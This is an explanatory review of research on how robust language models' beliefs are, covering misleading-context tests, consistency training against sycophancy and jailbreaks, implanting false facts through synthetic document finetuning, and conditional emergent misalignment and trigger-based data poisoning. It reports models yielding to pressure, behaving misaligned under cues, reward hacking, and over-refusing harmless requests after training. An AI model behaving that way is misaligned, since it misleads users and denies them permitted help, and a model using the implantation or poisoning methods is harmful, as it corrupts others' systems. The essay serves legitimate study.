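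It is harder to tell whether the remaining gap between belief and action comes from the models or from the tasks. Researchers could largely settle this by giving the newest models the prediction market test twice, once with only the market's price and once with the break-even probability written out. If the models bet correctly only in the second version, they have trouble working out what a belief implies for a bet. If they still bet against their stated probability when given the break-even probability, the number they state probably doesn't guide their choice.

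## Whether well-connected beliefs are harder to dislodge

Models sometimes abandon a correct answer because something in the context misleads them. One proposal is that a belief resists misleading input better when it fits well with the model's other beliefs, so this fit could help predict which answers are at risk. For example, a person who knows only that Canberra is the capital of Australia may give way to a friend who insists on Sydney. They would have more reason to hold out if they also knew that parliament and the foreign embassies are in Canberra, because they would have to be wrong about those too.

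The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web, in which revising a central belief forces changes in many others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) builds on this picture and separates a belief's centrality from its certainty, which is how strongly someone holds it. People can be certain of what they ate for breakfast, though almost nothing else depends on it. The proposal that well-connected beliefs are harder to dislodge is about centrality, but centrality is hard to tell apart from certainty because related facts also support a belief and so tend to make it more certain.

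One belief can be more robust than another just because the model is more certain of it, whatever its connections to other beliefs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 in one fact and 0.999 in another. For each fact, it then reads a false remark by another AI system and judges that remark 20 times more likely if the fact is wrong than if it is right. The odds on the first fact fall from 99:1 to 99:20, a credence of 0.83, while the odds on the second fall from 999:1 to 999:20, a credence of 0.98. Before the remarks, the model would probably have answered both questions correctly in thirty runs out of thirty, so those runs would not have revealed the difference in certainty.

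Most of the evidence comes from comparing beliefs that models already have. Such comparisons can show that connectedness and robustness are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

### Facts with well-known neighbours

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 runs. When they then showed the model responses attributed to other AI systems that all gave the same plausible but wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. One question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis after seeing responses that all named him.

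Since repeated sampling had not revealed this weakness, Xu and colleagues propose a score that also uses related questions, which they call neighbours. For a question with *m* neighbours, its Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB) is

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}_0 \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of runs in which the model answers the original question correctly, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for neighbour *i*. The second factor is a geometric mean, which low values pull down sharply. If a model always answers the original question and three of its four neighbours correctly, but gets the fourth right in only one run out of ten, the ordinary mean for the neighbours is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.56. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the whole score is zero.

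The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the neighbours, and human experts checked them. Each of the 2,000 questions has about eight. Some ask about an attribute or consequence of the correct answer, and others require picking the correct answer out from similar candidates.

For the main test, Xu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in every run, and compared the 35 percent with the highest NCB to the 35 percent with the lowest. They added misleading context that came either from supposed peers or from documents. Some versions stated the wrong answer outright, while others contained only true statements about a wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that each model lost after a single misleading item.

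| Model | Peers, high NCB | Peers, low NCB | Documents, high NCB | Documents, low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The high-NCB facts lost less accuracy in all eight comparisons, by about 7 to 11 points. This kind of gap appeared in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But even the high-NCB facts lost more than a tenth of their accuracy.

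The same Qwen3 model also kept much more of its accuracy in this experiment than in the first. When all its supposed peers agreed on a wrong answer, it still got 62 percent of the low-NCB questions and 81 percent of the high-NCB questions right. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the choice of questions or the exact prompt, so 33.8 percent is not a typical figure.

One published case suggests how a missing connection could do harm. A model always answered that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine, but answered no when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County. When the context placed a different town, Burnham Junction, in that county, the model gave Burnham Junction as the railroad's starting point instead. Another case is less convincing because the second question left out a title and could have been about a different person.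 A model named Queen Emma as co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, then answered no when asked whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii.

Despite its name, NCB measures knowledge more than consistency. It compares the model's answers about neighbours with the truth rather than with its other answers, so a false belief that fitted perfectly with other false beliefs would score zero.

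### Stability across a model's other beliefs

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a different measure, which does not require the beliefs to be true. In its example, a hypothetical model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile, because the model has not ruled out an alternative.

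To put a number on this, Dies and colleagues take every claim in a set that the model does not reject. For each one, they ask whether the belief would survive if that claim were true. The graded stability of a belief *P* is the share of these claims under which it does:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{|X|}$$

*X* is the set of claims other than *P* that the model does not reject, and *t* is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. A stability of 0.88 means that the belief survives 88 percent of the claims in *X*.

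The probabilities come from a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The last group represents suspended judgement and consists of statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. To estimate the probability of *P* given *x*, the researchers give the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" and apply a probe trained on conditional sentences. Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Larger models were not consistently more stable. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the beliefs in a broadly similar order but gave values much closer to 1, so the absolute figures mean little by themselves.

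How strongly a model believed a statement typically explained 39 to 47 percent of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. To test whether stability affects behaviour independently of belief strength, Dies and colleagues paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each was true, then objected three times and recorded how much the probability of its first answer moved. It moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

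If the 36 results were independent coin flips, a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 29,000 attempts. They are not independent, because the same statements recur across models, but the direction is still unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is small, typically one to three percentage points per objection, and the 95 percent confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. A model whose confidence rose under challenge also counts as having moved.

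The measure fits the Oslo example less well than it seems to, because nearly all of the roughly 7,250 statements in the city data have nothing to do with Oslo. Dies and colleagues weight all claims equally, so if there are a thousand statements the model does not reject, the rival claim about Sweden lowers Oslo's stability by only 0.001. The score therefore depends mostly on how often an unrelated sentence, such as one about the Indian city of Surat, changes the probe's reading. That makes it more like a test for context-dependent inconsistency, applied to activations instead of answers. To measure connections, the score would have to give more weight to claims that bear on the belief. Dies and colleagues suggest comparing equal weighting with other schemes in later work.

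### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A popular topic appears in many training documents, so a model is likely to store any one fact about it firmly and also to know many related facts, whether or not it connects them. Both measures could then predict robustness even when connections between facts contribute nothing to it.

There is some evidence for this. Xu and colleagues had another language model rate the popularity of their questions from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for high-NCB questions and 4 for low-NCB ones, and the high-NCB questions were easier. University of Arizona News' *Study*, which summarises research on seven older models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, reports that all of them were easier to mislead on obscure topics.

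Xu and colleagues' argument for NCB also doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation for a high score. They assume that a model which has only memorised an isolated fact will do about as well as guessing on the neighbouring questions. That is plausible for an obscure railway, but a model could have memorised each neighbouring fact about a famous scientist separately and still get a high score.

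Restricting the test to questions the model answered correctly in all 30 runs removes only part of the difference in certainty. A model with a 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly in any one run will still get all 30 right 55 percent of the time. Some of the remaining answers are therefore less certain than others, and obscure facts are probably overrepresented among the less certain ones.

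Dies and colleagues control for certainty better by matching statements on probability, though the match depends on the probe's accuracy. They also found that models tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable or unstable for their probability, with a median correlation between pairs of models of 0.23 to 0.31, depending on the subject. Such agreement would be expected if stability came partly from the statements themselves, for instance from their wording or how often their topics appear in training text. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate these shared factors from relations among a model's own beliefs.

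Researchers could separate the effects of familiarity and connectedness using a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2. They could count how often each fact appears in that text, then compare facts with equal counts but different numbers of known neighbours. If the gap in robustness disappeared, familiarity would be the better explanation.

### Teaching facts so that they last

A more direct approach is to change a model and see whether its beliefs become more robust. Xu and colleagues did this with 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B did not know. Unlike most implanted facts, these were true. They trained one copy of the model on many paraphrases of each question and answer, and another copy on questions and answers that drew on supporting information about the fact.

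Their own method, Structure-Aware Training (SAT), starts with the copy trained on paraphrases. The researchers freeze one version as a teacher and keep training another as a student. The student receives each question with extra text in front, and training moves its answer probabilities toward the teacher's for the question alone. Some of the extra text is about related facts, and some is ordinary web text on other subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

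| Training | Question alone | With misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.4 | 30.9 |
| Supporting information | 85.4 | 33.4 |
| SAT | 93.0 | 60.6 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as about 30 percent less brittleness. The figure corresponds to percentage points, since SAT raised accuracy under misleading context by 27 to 30 points over the other two methods. Compared with paraphrases alone, SAT cut the loss nearly in half, from 61.5 points to 32.4.

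The improvement is large, but connections between beliefs may not have caused it. SAT rewards the model for giving the same answer whatever text comes before the question. Xu and colleagues did not compare SAT with a version that used only the unrelated web text, so the related facts may have added nothing. The SAT model was also trained on 30,000 more examples after it had finished learning from paraphrases.

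The copy that learned from supporting information is closer to what the proposal recommends, but it did only slightly better than the paraphrase copy under misleading context. A cleaner experiment would start with a fact the model already knows, teach one copy related facts and another the same number of unrelated facts, then compare how easily the original fact could be dislodged in each.

### Training a model to ignore misleading cues

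SAT is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to related inputs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same idea against sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). A jailbreak is added text that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The paper pairs a clean prompt, which contains only a question or request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a misleading cue such as a user's preference for a wrong answer.

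Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt that it gave to the clean one. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) instead trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean prompt, but only over the closing stretch of text that both prompts share. Neither method needs anyone to write ideal answers, because the training targets come from the model itself. The table gives some of the results in percent.

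| Model and measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: correct on academic questions after sycophancy training | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: fulfilled harmful requests with a jailbreak | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answered harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

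Resistance to sycophancy rose by about 12 points in Gemma but by no more than about 3 in Gemini, which was already fairly resistant. BCT almost eliminated the effect of jailbreaks in Gemini, but the trained model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that looked harmful, whereas the original had refused almost none. The researchers tested this with 105 deliberately tricky requests, so ordinary users would see fewer such refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. They also warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much.

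Consistency training does not add connections between beliefs. If it makes answers more robust, robustness alone is poor evidence that a belief is well connected, because the model may just have learned to ignore a certain kind of text.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But they usually worsened sycophancy, which fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method.

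Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that changes easily with the prompt and reinforces behaviour that is already stable. Some of the methods have the model write several answers, then train it on the one with the highest score, such as the one it is most confident in. If half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest, choosing the best of three would pick a sycophantic answer 87.5 percent of the time. In most of their experiments, though, this selection seems to have mattered less than simply training the model on its own output.

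These results do not contradict DeepMind's. Irpan and colleagues used models that mostly answer well without a misleading cue, and for the jailbreak training they kept only requests the model refused in their clean form. A model that is already sycophantic produces worse examples for its own training.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for a drawback that DeepMind's sycophancy test could not detect, because the users in that test always suggested wrong answers. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT and two other methods. One of those two matches the model's attention patterns. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

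Gupta and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drops were about equal. Across the four methods, the drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong cues ranged from −0.02 to +0.07. Changing BCT's training data to reflect whether a cue was right did not solve the problem, and mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of cue.

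The effect of the training also depended on the cue's position. In every training example, the cue came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. The models also still used the small group of attention components that carries a cue to the answer. Resetting those components to their state without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors. The models seem to have learned to give less weight to a particular kind of remark in a particular place, and there is no sign that they came to hold their answers more firmly.

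The experiment shows that consistency training suppresses helpful hints along with harmful ones, but not that the trained models would also ignore a sound argument or a reliable source. The cues give no evidence, so a model that can't answer the question without them can't tell a correct cue from a wrong one. Following the cues would also have been a bad policy in training, where only about 20 percent were correct.

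### Firm facts under sustained pressure

Real users can press a point over many messages. Sokol and colleagues tested five propositions that a model should be especially reluctant to give up: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings took place, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose these because much else depends on them, although they consider the one about Madrid the most peripheral. In conversations of up to 20 turns, a user appealed to trust, raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and pointed to supposed contradictions in what the model had said. The user offered no evidence against the propositions.

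The first group was eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The second group was eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these withstood the appeals to trust and rejected the premises meant to trap them, but the researchers still got every model in the group to give way, mostly with arguments about the limits of its knowledge.

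This shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Each conversation was run five times, and the model was counted as failing if it failed in any of them. A model that gave way in 10 percent of independent runs would have a 41 percent chance of failing at least once in five. Suspending judgement also counted as a failure, though it is a much smaller error than declaring that the Earth is flat. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a conversation stopped at the first failure, so the number of turns is not a reliable measure of resistance.

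Some of the models may only have pretended to accept the claims. The role-play experiments described earlier showed that a model can assert a falsehood while hardly treating it as true. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to accept the claims hypothetically and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining answers may still have been pretence.

If connections protect beliefs, central beliefs should outlast peripheral ones that the model holds with equal certainty. Sokol and colleagues did not test clearly peripheral beliefs, so their results cannot confirm or refute this. Some of the 2025 models gave up the proposition about Madrid after relatively few turns, which fits the prediction, but one proposition per subject is too little evidence. The researchers also observed that models held their position until they ran out of rebuttals. They expect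 that people, more often than models, would keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even without an answer to a clever argument against it, but the study did not include people.

The Arizona researchers observed a different kind of failure in long conversations, where some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the answer a user got depended on when they asked. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest of the seven models to persuade, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably tell what those answers meant. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after a user had repeated it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of failure.

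### Robustness without stubbornness

Most of these tests reward a model for keeping its answer. A model that ignored everything a user said after the question would pass them, but it would be useless to a nurse who has just read the correct dose from a label. A better test measures how often a model changes its answer in response to valid corrections as well as misleading challenges. A simple score is the difference between the two rates:

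$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{valid correction}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{misleading challenge})$$

A model that always gives in and a model that never gives in both score 0. A model that accepts 90 percent of valid corrections and 10 percent of misleading challenges scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the corresponding difference between correct and wrong cues changed by between −0.07 and +0.02 after training. The models gave in less often but were no better at distinguishing correct cues from wrong ones.

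The test is fair only if a valid correction contains something the model can assess, such as a calculation it can check or a source it has reason to trust. The BeliefTrack puzzles described earlier meet this condition.

The test also has to include initially correct answers. University of Arizona News reports that four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. They may have been open to correction, but a model that changes any answer when questioned would do just as well. Giving the models the same second chance after correct answers would show which explanation is right.

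Xu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider their answers after the misleading context had taken effect. Among low-NCB questions, this reduced the loss due to peers from 28.8 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3 and from 28.3 to 17.9 percent in OLMo 2. Reasoning step by step before the first answer was less reliable, and in Qwen2.5 it increased the loss from 25.7 to 31.6 percent.

Neither NCB nor graded stability has yet passed a test that includes valid corrections. The NCB experiments covered only answers that were already right, so they cannot show whether good evidence would correct a well-connected error. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable, and they advise against treating stability as a score to maximise. Xu and colleagues warn that people could misuse their training method to protect false information from correction.

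A falsehood can also be easier to accept when it fits with other claims. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that models often accepted a rumour when a series of true statements made it part of a coherent story, even though none of the statements established it. Overall acceptance exceeded 65 percent in 12 of the 14 models tested.

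Training can apparently teach a model when to change its answer if it rewards the right changes. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Training that compared good and bad responses to both useful and harmful persuasion could teach it when to accept. Gupta and colleagues also describe an experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues in which the cues were right half the time. The training rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong, and the trained models still performed well when it was right.

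## Whether keeping beliefs separate limits the spread of error

If connections between beliefs help a model hold on to what is true, they may also help a falsehood spread. Suppose a model comes to believe that a certain solvent does not burn. If its beliefs are well connected, it may go on to recommend the wrong storage cabinet, underestimate an insurance premium and reject a correct safety sheet. If it keeps its beliefs separate, it may get only the question about the solvent wrong, so the same separation that makes a model contradict itself may also limit the damage from an error.

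### One web or many fragments

The idea of keeping beliefs separate comes from theories of how people store beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum contrast two of these theories in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. One takes Quine's web of belief literally, as a single network that guides all reasoning and action. The other holds that beliefs are stored in fragments, which a person can consult and revise independently.

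| | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | All beliefs sit in one database | Beliefs sit in separate structures, each accessible without the others |
| Revision | Changing a belief takes the whole set into account | Changes normally happen in one fragment at a time |
| Contradictions | When one belief changes, all the others adjust to remain consistent | A contradiction within a fragment triggers a revision, but one between fragments need not |
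| Copies | The store holds each belief only once | Several fragments may hold the same belief |
| Resistance | The hardest beliefs to change are those that would force the most other changes | The hardest beliefs to change are those with the most copies |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the evidence from psychology favours the view that beliefs are stored in separate fragments. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, an experimenter keeps ringing the bell but gives no food, and the dog eventually stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again without any new training. This effect, called renewal, also occurs in people and can survive as many as 160 rounds of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain it by proposing that the dog stored the association in a fragment tied to the first room, so the unlearning in the second room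 didn't change it.

People also keep using information after they have accepted that it is wrong. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90 percent of the people who had read the correction still referred to the paint or gas, for instance by blaming toxic fumes on burning paint. Yet over 90 percent remembered the correction when asked.

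A third line of evidence comes from repeated guesses. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that people who had used everything they knew the first time would gain nothing by guessing again, so the two guesses must draw on different fragments of a person's beliefs.

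Some of these results also fit a single store. The dog may have learned one rule with an exception, that the bell means food except in the other room. And averaging two guesses helps whenever their errors are not perfectly correlated. If each guess has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1 + \rho)}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging two estimates removes a fifth of the variance. Separate fragments of knowledge would lower the correlation, but so would random noise in how a person turns one body of knowledge into a number. Averaging several samples from a language model can help for the same reason, even though every sample comes from the same weights.

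This would not trouble Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who see no important difference between two databases and a single database that a person can access only half of at a time. That view may be reasonable for explaining why answers vary. But an error stays in one part of a database only if the parts change separately, and parts that are retrieved separately do not necessarily change separately.

### Whether fragments explain anything

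Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes everyday cases that are hard to explain with a single set of beliefs. When someone asks Lucille what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* is called, she doesn't know. When they ask whether it was Gretl, she says yes without hesitation. No single credence is both low enough to explain her first response and high enough to explain her second. In another case, a power cut interrupts a film, and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same electricity. The viewer knows that computers need power but doesn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

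Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, accepts that such cases are common but denies that fragments explain them. Norby describes a man, Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two are parallel. The directions he gives sometimes fit the first two beliefs and sometimes the third. A fragmentation theorist would say that the beliefs sit in different fragments and guide him only when their fragment is active. But if "active" just means that the beliefs are guiding him, this explanation amounts to saying that he acts on a belief when he acts on it. Psychologists might discover what brings each belief to mind, such as a particular cue, but then the cue would explain his behavior and the fragment would add nothing.

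Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to any real division in memory. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, even though the same memory system stores both. Another problem is that acting on a claim in some circumstances is not enough to count as believing it. Someone may go along with a false description of a stranger just to keep a conversation going. This also applies to language models, which can act on a claim in one context because they are playing a role.

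Egan's cases show that people cannot always use what they know, but not that their beliefs are divided into separate groups, or fragments. The notion of a fragment would be useful if the beliefs in a group came to mind together and changed together. A cue that brought up one belief would then bring up the rest of its group, and learning under that cue would change the group while leaving other beliefs alone. Researchers can test this more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can choose the model's training text and run the same model again in any context.

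### The argument that division contains error

The argument for keeping beliefs separate has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A system's beliefs sit in separate fragments.
2. Revision happens within one fragment at a time.
3. So an error that enters one fragment stays there.
4. So a divided system suffers less from error than a unified one.

Even if both premises are true, the final conclusion needs more support. Suppose a system stores ten separate copies of the correct dose of a medicine and uses each equally often. An error in one copy makes 10 percent of its answers about the dose wrong, whereas an error in a unified system, which has only one copy, would make all of them wrong. But if all ten copies are wrong and a correction reaches only one, 90 percent of the answers remain wrong. The same correction would fix every answer in a unified system.

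Let *c* be the share of revisions that replace a wrong belief with a correct one, and suppose that the others do the reverse. In a system with *k* fragments, the average gain in accuracy from a revision is

$$\frac{c - (1 - c)}{k} = \frac{2c - 1}{k}$$

A unified system has a *k* of 1. If 80 percent of revisions are corrections, a unified system gains 0.6 per revision on average, and a system with ten fragments gains 0.06. Keeping beliefs separate therefore helps on average only if errors outnumber corrections. It could still be worthwhile if a single error affecting the whole system would be disastrous.

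In earlier work, Egan argued that fragmentation can be an advantage for people too. Even a mind with unlimited processing power could be better off fragmented, Egan claimed, depending on how perception and its other ways of forming beliefs work. Many philosophers instead excuse fragmentation as a result of limited mental capacity. For example, fragmentation would help a mind that accepts every input before checking it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum defend a controversial theory that people work this way, automatically believing whatever they hear or read and needing effort to reject it afterwards. A unified mind of this kind would adjust all its beliefs to fit each new falsehood, while a fragmented one would still hold the evidence against it in other fragments. That evidence is useful only if the mind eventually compares the fragments, so complete separation would remove the benefit.

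### Implanting falsehoods to see how far they spread

An error introduced to a language model in conversation stays contained because it exists only in the context and disappears when the conversation ends. The same is true of a correction. This containment results from keeping the weights fixed, so it doesn't show whether beliefs stored in the weights are separate from one another. Researchers can test that by putting a falsehood into the weights and seeing which other answers change.

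Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in language models, mostly Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change a model's beliefs, but their experiments also test whether changing one belief affects others. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of implanting the fact.

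For prompting, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes particular weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the capital of France. They had to break each description into single-sentence edits for this method. The third method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains a model on invented documents that treat the falsehood as true. They generated 40,000 documents for each fact, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web texts.

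One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it spread, Slocum and colleagues gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and asked about the falsehood's consequences, such as safety rules for bakery kitchens. They also asked for Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from several assumptions. One example was a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth better, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

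Falsehoods implanted by prompting or SDF spread to all three kinds of question, though the least plausible ones had less effect on the practical tasks. A model trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Falsehoods implanted by direct editing mostly failed to spread. Falsehoods from SDF also spread across languages. The SDF documents were all in English, but the models expressed the falsehoods just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

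Slocum and colleagues then challenged the falsehoods by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, asking it to find mistakes in a text containing the falsehood, or having a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the falsehood, and edited models also did poorly. After SDF, models usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Extra reasoning made little difference in tests with Qwen3 32B, which rarely changed sides partway through its reasoning.

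They also compared the model's internal representations of these falsehoods with those of true statements. After both prompting and SDF, ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But prompted models often abandoned the same falsehoods when challenged, so a statement being classified as true by such a probe doesn't show that the model believes it firmly.

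For a stricter comparison, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested them on the remaining one. The table summarises the results for SDF.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Usually survived challenges | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
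| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Detected them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | No | Detected them |

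The results for events after the training cutoff are weak evidence that the model's beliefs changed, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible. The model also did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the stricter probes detected. The probes may have picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

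Overall, the experiments count against the premise that revision stays within one fragment, at least when a model learns from varied documents. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer different prompts to write the same number of documents (40,000), results on direct questions were much the same, but the falsehood had far less influence on answers to indirect ones. An error may therefore stay fairly local if training text repeats it in one form, but it is likely to spread if it appears as background fact in many kinds of text.

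The gravity example shows that even an implanted belief can affect some tasks and not others. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Fragmentation theory predicts this kind of pattern. The separation gave little protection to anyone who needed the physics problems solved, because the information that the law was false did not affect how the model solved them.

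Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models could recognise the warning when asked about it, but training on the documents still implanted all but the least plausible falsehoods about as well as it did without the notice. Language models therefore seem to share the weakness that would make separate fragments of belief useful, since training can make them absorb a claim without checking it, but the claims they absorb this way spread well beyond one fragment.

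Role-play was better at keeping the falsehoods contained. When the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a falsehood was true, the model did not believe the falsehood without those instructions. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents than in conversations.

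### Errors that return with their old setting

Research on emergent misalignment offers a closer parallel to the dog and the bell. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

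As in renewal, a response that a model learns to suppress in one setting can come back in another. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when instructed to answer in a format that resembled code.

The parallel with the dog is limited, because the dog's original response returns, whereas the models also behave badly in ways that their training examples never showed. Misbehaviour also differs from false belief, and a single set of weights could have learned to respond differently to code without storing anything twice. Still, the cue brings out a whole range of behaviour that training in other settings fails to remove, which is close to what would make the notion of a fragment useful. The separation is incomplete,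 because these kinds of corrective training often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present.

This kind of separation protects people whose questions never contain the cue, but adding good examples can also help create the separation. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments with poisoned training data, which links a trigger to an unwanted behaviour, in this case answering in German. A model trained only on poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. Adding clean lists without the trigger brought the behaviour out, and the effect grew with more of them. A possible explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned lists connects the behaviour with the task in general. When it also sees clean lists, the trigger distinguishes the two kinds.

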